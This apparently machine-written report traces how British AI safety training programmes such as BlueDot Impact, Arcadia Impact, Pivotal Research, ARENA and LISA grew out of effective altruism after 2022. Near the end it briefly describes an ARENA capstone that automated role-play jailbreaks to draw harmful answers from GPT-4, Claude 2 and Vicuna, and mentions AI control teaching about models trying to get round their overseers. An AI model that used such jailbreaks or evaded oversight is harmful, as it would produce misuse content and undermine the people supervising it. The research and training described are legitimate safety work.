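# From effective altruism to AI safety: how Britain's talent programmes changed their names after 2022, and what else changed

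## What did the British route into AI safety look like before the change?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. In Britain, many of the field's early recruits came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that developed largely in Oxford around 2011 and whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. A student who became worried about AI in 2018 had quite likely encountered the subject in a university EA group, and the people who advised, funded and hired that student were often effective altruists too.

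Since 2022 the main British routes into AI safety have had different names. BlueDot Impact runs courses, ARENA trains engineers for safety research, Arcadia Impact runs programmes in London, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) provides a shared office there. Over the same period, several effective altruism organisations in Oxford closed, separated or changed focus. Perhaps the same people carried on the same work under new names. Testing that requires a fairly precise account of the older route, which ran from about 2015 to 2022.

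### Effective altruism and its Oxford institutions

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the movement, explains how it got its name in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*. Two Oxford groups wanted to register together as a charity so that they could pay staff. The charity's working title was High Impact Alliance. In December 2011 seventeen people voted on a shortlist that included Rational Altruist Community and Evidence-based Philanthropy Association, and Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin. MacAskill expected it to be the name of a legal entity that the public would never hear of, and he thought the idea too abstract to catch on.

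The Oxford institutions that matter here are these:

- Giving What We Can, which began in 2009, is a community of people who pledge a substantial part of their income to effective charities; the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* gives it 64 members after a year.
- 80,000 Hours, which started in 2011, advises people on careers that do a lot of good.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began as the umbrella charity for those two and went on to run conferences, an online forum and grants for local groups.
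- The Future of Humanity Institute, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
- The Global Priorities Institute brought philosophers and economists together to study how one should compare ways of doing good.
- The Forethought Foundation, which CEA helped to start in 2018, supported research on the same kind of question.

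### Why effective altruists came to rank AI risk highly

Effective altruists use the term "cause area" for a problem that one might work on, such as global health, animal welfare or AI risk. They compare cause areas to decide where effort does the most good, which they call cause prioritisation. They usually judge a cause area by how large the problem is, how few people already work on it, and how much difference extra work would make.

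AI risk did well on the second question because almost nobody was working on it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, at about $1 million each. In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for such research at still well under $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker funded mostly by the foundation Good Ventures and now called Coefficient Giving, announced that year that AI risk would be a major priority. Its staff called this a larger "bet" than their other focus areas, though not necessarily in money.

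Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put numbers on the argument. He estimated the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1 and 10%, and annual spending on the problem at $10 million. He thought doubling the effort would cut the existing risk by about 1%. If the risk were 1%, that would be a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, this reduction would save some 800,000 lives in expectation, for a sum that a single rich donor could supply. People who accept longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, arrive at a figure many times larger.

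Every input there is a guess. Wiblin's own scores were 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and only 4 out of 8 for solvability, so the argument is weakest on solvability and rests mostly on the size of the stakes. Someone who distrusts multiplying small probabilities by enormous outcomes, or who gives little weight to people who don't yet exist, can reject it without disputing any facts about AI.

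Support for AI safety grew gradually among effective altruists. According to *EA Survey 2024*, global health and poverty clearly led in 2015, the first year of the survey, and AI risk had drawn level by 2024. More involved members were more likely to favour longtermist causes. In the 2022 round of the *EA Survey*, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave top priority only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-term one, compared with 26% and 31% of less engaged respondents. This could mean that involvement persuaded people, or that people unconvinced by the longtermist arguments left. Either way, a newcomer who joined because of malaria nets would find that more involved members cared more about AI.

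All this was well under way before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, by 80,000 Hours, traces the organisation's own warnings back to 2016.

### The route, as a newcomer would meet it

Before 2022, much of Britain's AI safety field-building took place within effective altruism and under its name. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building as work aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". This includes building a talent pipeline, which is the sequence of courses, fellowships, offices and contacts that takes a newcomer to a job in the field.

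The best evidence on which parts of the pipeline mattered comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Its staff asked about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, what had helped them along the way. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports the results for student and local groups, and an overview by Rose covers the rest. The sample has limits here because it included people from many countries and from causes other than AI. It was also invitation-only and consisted mainly of success stories, so it provides little evidence about anyone the route put off. Rose thinks most of the recorded influences fell between 2015 and 2018.

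People typically started in a student group. Respondents had been 20 on average when they first heard of EA or related ideas. Asked to name the few things that had affected them most, they listed EA groups more often than any of the other influences that Rose looked for. University groups accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the influence that respondents credited to groups, and four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) accounted for 44% on one count and 53% on another. Two of the four are British, which partly explains why Britain mattered so much to the field. A fair number of respondents had founded or organised the group they credited, so it also gave them their first experience of the work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) funded many groups. Its *Our history* records the first Community Building Grants in 2018, nearly $900,000 in grants in 2019,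 and full-time organisers in 20 locations by 2020.

Students rarely had a separate AI safety society to join instead. Organisers in Cambridge had started reading groups on the subject, but the EA Forum's list of posts about field-building shows no announcements of student AI safety groups before 2022, when Harvard's appeared in June and an account of Oxford's in September. Contributors compile that list by tagging posts, so it may miss earlier groups.

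The next step was an introductory fellowship, which was a reading group rather than a research post. The EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship*, in its 2021 version, describes weekly readings and discussions over 6 to 10 weeks for groups of 3 to 10 people, and places the fellowship in the early or middle part of a local group's "funnel". Oxford's version was called the Arete Fellowship. Students found it through notices such as the Oxford Mathematical Institute's *Effective Altruism Oxford’s Arete Fellowship*, which offered 1.5 to 2 hours of reading and a 90-minute discussion each week for six weeks. The topics ran from effective charities, through the moral claims of animals and future generations, to AI safety, existential risk and finally high-impact careers.

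That order mirrors the wider route into AI safety. Nobody had to be interested in AI to sign up. Within a few weeks, a student who came to learn which charities work would read the argument that future people matter, then the argument that AI threatens them, and then be invited to think about a career. More experienced members led the discussions. A 2023 version of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introductory fellowship guide to running and planning* still calls for this, and warns organisers that a badly run fellowship can put off people who might otherwise have been interested.

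People deciding on a career could turn to 80,000 Hours for articles, a podcast and individual advice. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 50.7% of respondents said it was important in getting them involved in EA. In *EA Survey 2022* the share was 58.0%, ahead of personal contact with effective altruists (44.0%) and EA groups (36.8%). These surveys covered how people got into EA rather than AI safety, but Rose's respondents, most of whom had longtermist work in view, also placed 80,000 Hours among the strongest influences. The others were CEA, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. 80,000 Hours, CEA and the Future of Humanity Institute all began in Oxford.

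A student who was still keen would then apply to EA Global, the conference series that CEA had run since 2015, or to one of the smaller EAGx conferences that local organisers put on from 2016. The conversations there probably mattered more than the talks. A second-year student could sit down for half an hour with someone who hired researchers or gave out grants. When Rose counted conversations with specific people as a separate influence, they received about 30% of the credit, compared with roughly 40% for organisations, 15% for books and articles, and 10% for groups and discussion platforms. Rose is cautious about this result because it comes from a single measure, but it fits with CEA's decision to count the connections people made at its events.

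The last step was a grant, a research fellowship or a job. CEA launched Effective Altruism Funds in 2017 and distributed $9.8 million through them in 2019, across a variety of causes. Open Philanthropy also made grants, and the Oxford institutes and CEA itself hired people. By 2022, 80,000 Hours had a web form for people interested in longtermist work, and with their consent it passed their answers to employers and to more than 100 donors and entrepreneurs. Some of these were "regrantors", who could recommend grants from the Future Fund, a large new pot of money. Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive and one of the seventeen voters in 2011, helped to design the form.

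### FTX

The Future Fund's money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's best-known donor, and he often told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of the EA idea of "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate more. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by September 2022, including $13.9 million to CEA, and that MacAskill was one of its advisers. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. In 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for what prosecutors described as the theft of over $8 billion from customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced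 to 25 Years*). He lost his appeal in June 2026, ABC News reported. In the week FTX collapsed, EA lost a major source of money and a good deal of its reputation, though how much of the later renaming this explains is a separate question.

### Five things that can change separately

"Rebranding" implies that only the name changed. A training programme has at least four other features that could change, so there are five to compare before and after 2022, including the name.

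A programme's branding is the name and purpose it states publicly. A programme is EA-branded if it presents itself under the name or stated ideas of effective altruism, as the Arete Fellowship did, and AI-safety-branded if it presents itself as being about AI safety, whatever its staff or funders believe. Staff matter here for where they came from, and on the old route they had often come up through the EA groups themselves. The old route's main funders were Open Philanthropy and CEA, which gave grants to groups. The Future Fund was also a funder, but only between February and November 2022. Entrants are the people admitted, and a large share of those in Rose's survey had come through the EA groups of a few famous universities. Culture, the hardest of these to define, includes what people read, the habit of comparing causes by expected value, whom they spend their evenings with, and which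 opinions they can assume others share.

A new name or a formal separation can leave much of an organisation unchanged, and EA's own history has an example of each. After the vote of December 2011, the same people continued the same work under a new name. In 2020 CEA spun off Giving What We Can and EA Funds under independent leadership but continued to provide their operational support. Trustees can change a name at one meeting, while employees have contracts, grants run for years, and a reading list stays the same until somebody rewrites it. A funder who pays for a course because it produces AI safety researchers has no obvious reason to stop when the course drops "effective altruism" from its title.

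Entrants are the likely exception, because the name is often all that a stranger sees. A software engineer who would never go to an effective altruism society might well apply for a course on AI safety. But a student who would have come for the charities and stayed for the AI week no longer has that route. If entrants do change, some of them will be staff a few years later, and the culture may change with them. A comparison made soon after a renaming could therefore find almost no difference, even where the renaming eventually mattered a great deal.

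ChatGPT was released to the public in the same month that FTX failed, and many people with no tie to effective altruism became interested in AI risk. Some of them would have come to these programmes whatever they were called.

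## Which EA groups became separately named organisations?

Two of the main British training bodies for AI safety grew directly out of EA groups. BlueDot Impact came out of the Cambridge group, which later changed its own name too, and Arcadia Impact is the new name of an organisation that supported student groups in London. Pivotal Research, which runs fellowships in London, fits this pattern less closely because it began in Switzerland and never had "effective altruism" in its name.

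| Organisation | Before | Legal body | Subject | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Courses at EA Cambridge | New company, 2023 | Dropped alternative proteins, kept AI, added biosecurity | Now mainly professionals |
| Meridian | EA Cambridge | Same company, new name in 2024 | Several causes, as before | People in Cambridge |
| Arcadia Impact | London EA Hub | Same company, new name in 2023; a charity since 2025 | Several causes, with most growth in AI | Students, and now professionals too |
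| Pivotal Research | Swiss Existential Risk Initiative | Same organisation, new name in 2024 | AI and biosecurity | Researchers at an early stage, now in London |

None of the four new names mentions AI. People outside the movement learn from the titles of the courses and fellowships that these organisations work on AI safety. In Cambridge, those titles were in use before the new name.

### The Cambridge courses

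In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a reading group that discussed papers and blog posts. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, while experienced members kept having to explain the same ideas. Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge discussed this in November 2020 with Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, and Ngo offered to put together a reading list that started from the basics. Between January and March 2021 they tested it with ten people who led AI safety groups around the world.

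The course became AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In October 2021, Ngo wrote in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* that EA Cambridge had spent a year designing and running the programme, that Erwan ran it, and that Ngo himself had designed the curriculum. Erwan, who later headed BlueDot, was therefore running the course for an EA group before BlueDot existed.

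That summer's round ran online with about 170 participants and 30 facilitators, according to Cambridge EA's *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*. For the next round, from January to March 2022, Cambridge EA offered two tracks, one on governance and one on technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Facilitators could claim £800 for about four hours' work a week over eight weeks, or roughly £25 an hour.

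By then the group was a legal entity. Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* dates the incorporation of Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC to 30 September 2021. (A CIC, or community interest company, is a type of British company that has to benefit the community.) In 2021, therefore, the course had an AI safety title and an EA organisation behind it. When BlueDot took over, the course kept its title and curriculum.

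### BlueDot's founding and what it left in Cambridge

Erwan, Jamie Bernardi and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022, three months before FTX failed, with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. Bernardi was a Cambridge physics graduate who had spent two years as a machine learning engineer and had worked part-time on safer algorithms with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) describes leaving his job to do that research full-time and meeting the other two in Cambridge, where Erwan needed someone to run the AI safety course. Bernardi meant to continue his research alongside it, but demand for the course grew quickly and took up his time.

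When BlueDot Impact announced itself later that year, it said the team had split off because they wanted an organisation that could focus solely on the courses. The second of its two courses at the time, Alternative Protein Fundamentals, covered substitutes for meat and other animal products, a standard subject for effective altruists concerned about farm animals.

People who worked on biosecurity complained about the new name because a Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases was already called BlueDot. BlueDot Impact replied that its course websites, such as the one for AGI Safety Fundamentals, were for the moment more public-facing than its own name. The change probably mattered less to applicants as a result, since they could still apply to the course they had heard of.

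BlueDot Impact became a separate legal entity on 27 June 2023, ten months after its founding, according to Companies House's *Filing history for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*. At its launch it had described itself as a "non-profit project", so presumably another body held its money until then.

The parent group carried on without the courses. On 8 May 2024 Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC became Meridian Impact CIC, keeping the same company number. Meridian now runs a workspace and a community in central Cambridge. It has a large AI safety contingent, along with people who work on biosecurity, global health, animal welfare and the long-term future. Meridian kept the old EA mix of causes after the AI course moved to a specialist body.

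### How a cohort course works

Unlike most free online courses, BlueDot's courses put people in small groups, or cohorts. Applicants describe their background on a form, and the organisers group those they accept by what they already know, so that machine learning researchers don't have to sit through an introduction to neural networks. Each group reads the same material and then discusses it on a video call. A facilitator who knows the field leads the call, answers questions and keeps the conversation on the subject. In the earlier versions, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, participants then did a final project in which they consolidated their views and began to put them into practice.

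Erwan's team took this model from the EA introductory fellowships and changed the syllabus. The Arete Fellowship left AI until its later weeks, while the Cambridge course started with machine learning and went straight on to the risks from AI.

People in a cohort have a reason to do the reading, because four or five others will notice if they haven't. In the summer of 2021, about 120 of the 168 people admitted attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Free online courses without groups typically lose most of their students.

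The course seems to have changed rather few minds about the danger. Of the 83 participants who filled in the feedback form that summer, 49% reported no change in how risky they thought future AI systems would be, 42% had become more concerned and 5% less. Half of the participants didn't answer, and those who did were probably keener. Still, many people seem to have arrived already worried and wanting to find out what they could do.

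*2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), a retrospective by the people who ran the course, reports that 5% of participants worked on AI safety before the course and 37% did about two years later. There is no comparison group, and some participants would have entered the field anyway, because the course admitted people who were already considering it and the field was hiring much faster by 2024.

The courses now take fewer weeks but no fewer hours. In 2021 participants did about two hours of reading and 90 minutes of discussion a week for seven weeks, or roughly 25 hours, plus an optional project. BlueDot Impact now pairs two to three hours of reading with a two-hour session for about eight people, and most of its courses take 25 to 30 hours. Participants can spread this over five weeks or do it in five days, which is easier for professionals such as civil servants or software engineers, who can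 take a week's leave. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of whether people learn as much, or make friends as they did over two months, when the course takes a week.

BlueDot Impact now arranges its courses in a sequence and recommends starting with AGI Strategy, which is open to people of any background and covers the incentives, the risks and the ways to contribute. People then choose Frontier AI Governance or Technical AI Safety, and those who can code may go on to a project with an expert mentor. BlueDot also offers a course on biosecurity, but no longer lists one on alternative proteins. It has dropped part of the EA range but kept AI and pandemics, which effective altruists usually rank as the greatest existential risks and longtermists care about most.

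### BlueDot's growth

BlueDot Impact's own *About us* page gives 400 participants for 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. The last figure is a running total, but it isn't clear whether the 3,500 covers only 2024 or everyone up to then, so a growth rate calculated from these figures would be unreliable. The page's timeline also dates the "first AI safety course" to 2022 and the expansion into AI governance to 2023, although EA Cambridge had run the AI safety course in 2021 and a governance track by early 2022.

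BlueDot's funding grew even faster than its courses. It raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and by 2026 its total had reached $71 million. An older summary on its website lists 5,000 people trained and $35 million raised, and both figures have about doubled since then. BlueDot has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year.

BlueDot's team moved from Cambridge to London in 2023, when, as Bernardi recounts, it was teaching British policymakers about AI. In 2026 BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco, though a good part of the staff remains in London. Its courses are online and take people from everywhere, and most participants in the summer of 2021 were already from outside Britain. BlueDot is still one of the main ways into AI safety for people in Britain, but it is becoming hard to call it a British organisation.

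BlueDot Impact's work now has three parts. Its courses find people and teach them the basics. In-person programmes then give some of them the contacts and context they need to get started. Grants pay for a career change or a new project, and it has awarded $12.6 million of these, equal to a little under a fifth of all it has raised. To explain why it offers more than courses, it says in its profile on a jobs website that "training alone isn't enough" and that it also helps people find jobs or start organisations.

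BlueDot now covers most of the older EA route by itself, from the first reading group to the grant. The main part it leaves out is comparing causes, so newcomers to its AGI Strategy course aren't asked to weigh AI against malaria before going further.

### From the London EA Hub to Arcadia Impact

Arcadia's history is closer to an ordinary renaming. Its co-director Joe Hardie told Gergő Gaspar of *The Field Building Blog* that he had started an EA group as a student at Sussex University, knowing little about EA at the time. Through the community he met others who wanted to organise groups full-time after graduating, which Open Philanthropy was then offering to fund. They chose London because its universities had plenty of talented students and too few organisers.

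The London Effective Altruism Hub CIC was registered on 18 September 2022 and renamed Arcadia Impact CIC on 14 November 2023, according to Companies House's *Filing history for ARCADIA IMPACT CIC (14362810)*. Hardie was a director before and after the change. Arcadia Impact announced it publicly around the new year, saying it had existed "for over a year as London EA Hub" and had recently rebranded.

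It was doing three things at that point. First, it was supporting the EA groups at Imperial College, University College London (UCL), King's College London and the London School of Economics. Staff mentored the student organisers, ran retreats and got the groups to work together. Over 200 students had applied to the groups' reading groups since the hub started.

The second was Safe AI London (SAIL), which helped people in the city find careers reducing risks from advanced AI. It ran in-person reading groups, including versions of the BlueDot course.

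The third was the shared office, which began as a project of UCL's EA group and kept the old acronym, LEAH, after the organisation gave it up. In the eight and a half months after the office moved premises in May 2023, Arcadia Impact counted 191 different users, over 2,800 visits and more than 21,000 hours. The average visit lasted about seven and a half hours, roughly a full working day. Most users were either independent or the only person from their organisation working in London.

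Only SAIL was purely about AI. Judging by that list, the work didn't change with the new name in November 2023, and most of the shift towards AI came afterwards.

### LASR Labs and Arcadia's other AI programmes

Arcadia's best-known programme is LASR Labs, short for London AI Safety Research Labs. It takes people who want to join a technical safety team within about a year and has them write a research paper. According to LASR Labs, the summer 2026 round lasts 13 weeks, full-time and in person, with a stipend of £11,000. Participants spend the first week reading and criticising a handful of possible projects, because judging which research is worth doing can take years to learn. They then state their preferences, the organisers put them into teams of three or four under an experienced supervisor, and each team has 12 weeks to write and submit its paper. The supervisors have mostly come from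 Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute and leading universities.

LASR reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and that half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. But LASR selects people who are already well prepared. Hardie told Gaspar that applicants have to pass a coding test, and that most understand AI safety fairly well by the time they apply, many of them from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. So the 90% figure reflects selection as much as training. Because many applicants to Arcadia's research programme come from BlueDot's course, the Cambridge and London offshoots of EA now also work as consecutive steps.

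The AI Safety Engineering Taskforce (ASET) is for experienced engineers, who need not have worked on safety before. It works remotely, recruits around the world and produces software rather than papers. Its first project was a contribution to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free toolkit for testing what AI models can do. At first, Arcadia found engineers mostly through its own contacts.

Orion, the third programme, trains students for AI governance. It began with three parts:

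- An accelerator opens with an intensive week in which policy students learn how AI works, including some of the mathematics and the hardware supply chain, and follows it with two weeks on a project.
- A mentoring scheme pairs students with people who work in AI governance.
- A pilot internship placed two students with think tanks.

Hardie sees the one-week course as filling a gap, since training in policy rarely covers the technical side.

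When Hardie spoke to Gaspar, five of Arcadia's seven full-time employees worked on AI programmes, although the organisation had set out to support EA student groups. Two of the five worked mostly on LASR Labs, and one each on ASET, Orion and an AI governance taskforce. Of the other two, one looked after the student groups and a general research programme, and Hardie handled operations. Arcadia's core budget was about $1.6 million a year, mainly from Open Philanthropy.

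The audience changed along with the subject. Hardie said that Arcadia now puts more emphasis on experienced professionals, while still including students. He attributed this to ChatGPT, after which AI became "much more visible" and people in the middle of their careers wanted to help.

### The EA work that Arcadia kept

Arcadia still helps student groups in London run their own Arete Fellowships. It also runs Impact Research Groups, an eight-week part-time programme in which about 40 students, mostly undergraduates, do a small research project with a mentor. The streams are animal welfare, global health, biosecurity, AI governance and technical AI safety. One team studied alternative proteins in China and South-East Asia, and another studied far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air of occupied rooms. Hardie says the programme appeals to students more than a reading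 group does because they get to do something.

SAIL, the student-facing programme with "AI" in its name, shrank by contrast. By the time of the interview it was mainly a website and a newsletter, because the staff had been busy with LASR and the others. A first-year student in London could still join an introductory EA fellowship with Arcadia's help, while Arcadia's dedicated AI programmes were mostly for people further along. So the EA label lasted longest in programmes for beginners.

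Arcadia's legal documents also combine AI safety with the broader aims of effective altruism. Charity Commission's *ARCADIA IMPACT* records that Arcadia registered as a charity on 27 February 2025, and CorpSignals' *Arcadia Impact Cic*, a commercial copy of company data, lists the old company as "converted / closed". The charity's formal purposes, in Charity Commission's *Governing document ARCADIA IMPACT*, begin with educating the public about global risks, including poverty, human health and animal welfare, but "in particular" the risks from AI. A second purpose, promoting the effective use of charitable resources, is close to a definition of effective altruism, though it does not use the name. Charities' purposes tend to be broad so that they can change their programmes without going back to the regulator, but these would let Arcadia put its effort back into poverty or animal welfare.

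### Pivotal Research

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) was the idea of a former director of EA Switzerland and ran research fellowships in Switzerland. In 2024 it became Pivotal Research and moved its summer fellowship to London. The organisation said it changed its name because its work was no longer confined to Switzerland, which would explain why it dropped "Swiss" but not why it dropped "Existential Risk".

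Pivotal moved its fellowship to London, but not the organisation itself, because Switzerland had few people in the field. Its staff had found that a fellowship lasting a couple of months a year can't create a local community, because the fellows leave when it ends. In London the fellows could work in the LISA office among people who did the same work all year. When the fellowship moved, CHERI's director became an adviser, and its programme director, Tobias Häberli, took over jointly with Tilman Räuker, formerly a research manager at ERA, another fellowship programme.

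A reader of the announcement on the EA Forum noticed a trend in names, pointing out that the movement now had two "Blue Dot"s and two "Pivotal"s, and that none of them had "effective", "institute" or "initiative" in its name.

The fellowship has kept its basic format. Fellows spend nine weeks in London on a research project, with a mentor from the field and a research manager. At first, applicants proposed a topic and Pivotal then found them a mentor. Since 2025, according to Pivotal Research's *Applications Open*, people have applied to mentors who already have a project in mind. Fellows have less freedom to choose a topic, but they are less likely to spend two of their nine weeks discovering that the question was too big. By early 2026, Pivotal Research was on its seventh cohort and paid fellows £6,000 to £8,000, up from £5,000 in 2024.

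Pivotal's subjects have shifted a little towards AI. In 2024 they were technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity, including pandemic preparedness. In 2025 the biology strand narrowed to "AI-Bio", the overlap of AI and biology, and the 2026 round covered the safety and governance of frontier AI systems. Pivotal hasn't abandoned biosecurity, though, since Tilman Räuker has announced a separate Frontier Biodefense Fellowship.

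## How did London get a training course and an office that never carried the EA name?

Unlike BlueDot, Meridian and Arcadia, ARENA and LISA never had an EA name or an EA parent to leave behind. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a free bootcamp of four to five weeks that teaches people who can already program the engineering behind AI safety research. LISA is the shared office where it takes place. Both owe a good deal to a London office that MATS, an American training programme, was using in spring 2023.

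### ARENA's borrowed syllabus

Callum McDougall, who now does interpretability research at Google DeepMind, founded ARENA in 2023. Much of the syllabus came from the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), run by the Californian AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, and from a deep learning curriculum by the AI researcher Jacob Hilton. ARENA also took MLAB's emphasis on exercises, so that people could use techniques rather than only read about them. The chapter on how models work inside drew heavily on open-source material by Neel Nanda, another DeepMind researcher.

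O'Rourke and McDougall's report on ARENA's second run argued that a lack of hands-on engineering experience was keeping people out of AI safety jobs. Universities weren't providing that experience. Some participants' undergraduate courses hadn't covered the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT.

The organisers didn't put effective altruism in the course's name or aims, though their 2023 report discussed whether "other EA groups" could run something similar.

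### The MATS office in Moorgate

The second run took place from 22 May to 30 June 2023 in a WeWork building in Moorgate, in the City of London, where MATS also had its London office. MATS, then called SERI MATS after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, pairs people who want to do AI safety research with experienced mentors.

ARENA told applicants that sharing the space would help them see what working on AI safety was like. It offered a stipend of about $3,000 to $4,500 for the six weeks, plus lunch and dinner. An organiser told one applicant that a tourist visa would probably be enough.

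MATS and ARENA participants mixed. Many MATS scholars wanted to study ARENA's exercises, and six of the fifteen in Nanda's group listed them among the three resources that had helped them most. One ARENA participant, who blogs as nix07, was doing MATS at the same time and had to miss two ARENA chapters.

Of the sixteen participants who answered the exit survey, thirteen strongly agreed that they now had more valuable connections in the field, but only five strongly agreed that they were more confident of being a good fit for it. One of the most common changes to people's career plans was realising how much they valued working alongside others with the same concerns. So participants were already getting the benefit that ARENA now credits to LISA when the course shared a rented office with one other programme.

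The run had been expensive, so O'Rourke and McDougall planned to hold the next one at a lower cost per desk with LISA, which had just found office space in London.

### A participant's five weeks

In ARENA's eighth run, from 25 May to 26 June 2026, most days start with a lecture, after which participants work through coding exercises in pairs and can call a teaching assistant over through Slack. Each evening they fill in a two-minute form. The organisers feed the answers about partners into an algorithm that looks for the people each participant works best with.

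The first week covers neural networks, which use a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training a network means adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Participants write this procedure themselves, including backpropagation, which works out which way to adjust each weight. The week is optional for people who know the material, but only two skipped it.

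In the second week participants build a transformer and then study how a trained one works, a field known as interpretability. A classic exercise uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a decent language model completes with "Mary". Participants copy internal signals from one run of the model into another and see when the answer changes, to find which parts of the network are responsible. This was the most popular week, chosen by 9 of the 26 people who finished the course. It also had too much material, and some participants thought they and others had got through only about half of it.

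The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Participants start with simple simulated environments, then move on to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. In that method, people compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the chatbot to score well with the second model.

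The fourth week covers evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Participants choose a possible harm, write a multiple-choice test for it with a language model's help, and run the test in Inspect, the government toolkit to which Arcadia's engineers have contributed. They then build an agent, a model that can use tools and take several steps by itself, and try to find out what it can do.

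Participants spend the last week on a capstone project. One 2023 project automated a way of getting chatbots to play characters who ignore the usual rules. The participants tested the method across 43 categories of misuse and got harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and an open model called Vicuna. In 2026 the week also included careers talks from MATS and Apollo Research, and one-to-one conversations with former participants who now work in the field.

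### How the syllabus changed

| | Second run, 2023 | Third run, January 2024 | Eighth run, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | 6 weeks | 4 weeks, first optional | 5 weeks, first optional |
| Neural networks | 5 days | 5 days | 1 week |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 days | 5 days | 1 week |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 5 days | 1 week |
| Other teaching | Training at scale, 4 days | None | Evaluations, 1 week |
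| Last part | Capstone project | Replicating a research paper | Capstone project |

After 2023 the organisers dropped the chapter on training at scale, which covered how to spread the training of a large model over many chips, and moved its most important parts into other chapters. Participants had given its structure a median score of 5 out of 10, and some complained that the ready-made software they had used hid the details they wanted to understand.

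ARENA's plan for January 2024 had no separate chapter on evaluations, but by the seventh run, at the start of 2026, the course spent a full week on them. The eighth run added new interpretability exercises, a chapter on alignment science, and new material on AI control, which covers ways of using a model safely even if it is trying to get round its overseers. One of the new exercises uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals to see what information is there.

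O'Rourke and McDougall were already worried in 2023 that interpretability took up too much of the course. They thought it was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much teaching material about it. If that's right, a syllabus can influence what a young field works on as well as reflect it, and adding or dropping a week affects what a few dozen new researchers a year feel ready to work on. Three years later, one participant was still asking whether interpretability should get less time.

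The skills are just as useful for ordinary AI development. O'Rourke and McDougall held back from covering some new topics, partly because good public teaching material might speed up the building of more capable AI. ARENA's main safeguard is to look for applicants who are likely to go into safety work.

Participants don't compare AI with other causes in any of these versions, since ARENA expects its applicants to care about AI safety already. A participant could finish the course without hearing an argument for effective altruism in class.

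The exercises are free online, but participants in the eighth run guessed that learning the same content alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five weeks on the course in London. One participant doubted that the speed mattered much, and thought the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course, and nobody has compared participants with a group who studied at home.

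The guesses for interpretability have also fallen, from 3.5 weeks of self-study in the sixth run to 3.2 in the seventh and 2.4 in the eighth. ARENA doesn't explain the fall. It may be because the mix of participants changed, or because AI systems have become much better at tutoring and writing code. If AI is the reason, the case for attending in person will depend more on the other people in the building.

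### LISA opens

The company behind LISA was formed on 19 June 2023, while ARENA's second run was under way in Moorgate, and LISA opened its office that September. Several of its staff had worked on MATS's London operation. The company's registered address was at first a serviced office building on Commercial Road in east London, according to Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a commercial summary of company data. The office is now in Shoreditch.

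Fox, Brozowski and colleagues set out the purpose in a founding statement. The early tenants were:

- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception
- Leap Labs, a small interpretability company
- BlueDot Impact
- ARENA
- the MATS extension, in which scholars carry on with their research after the main programme.

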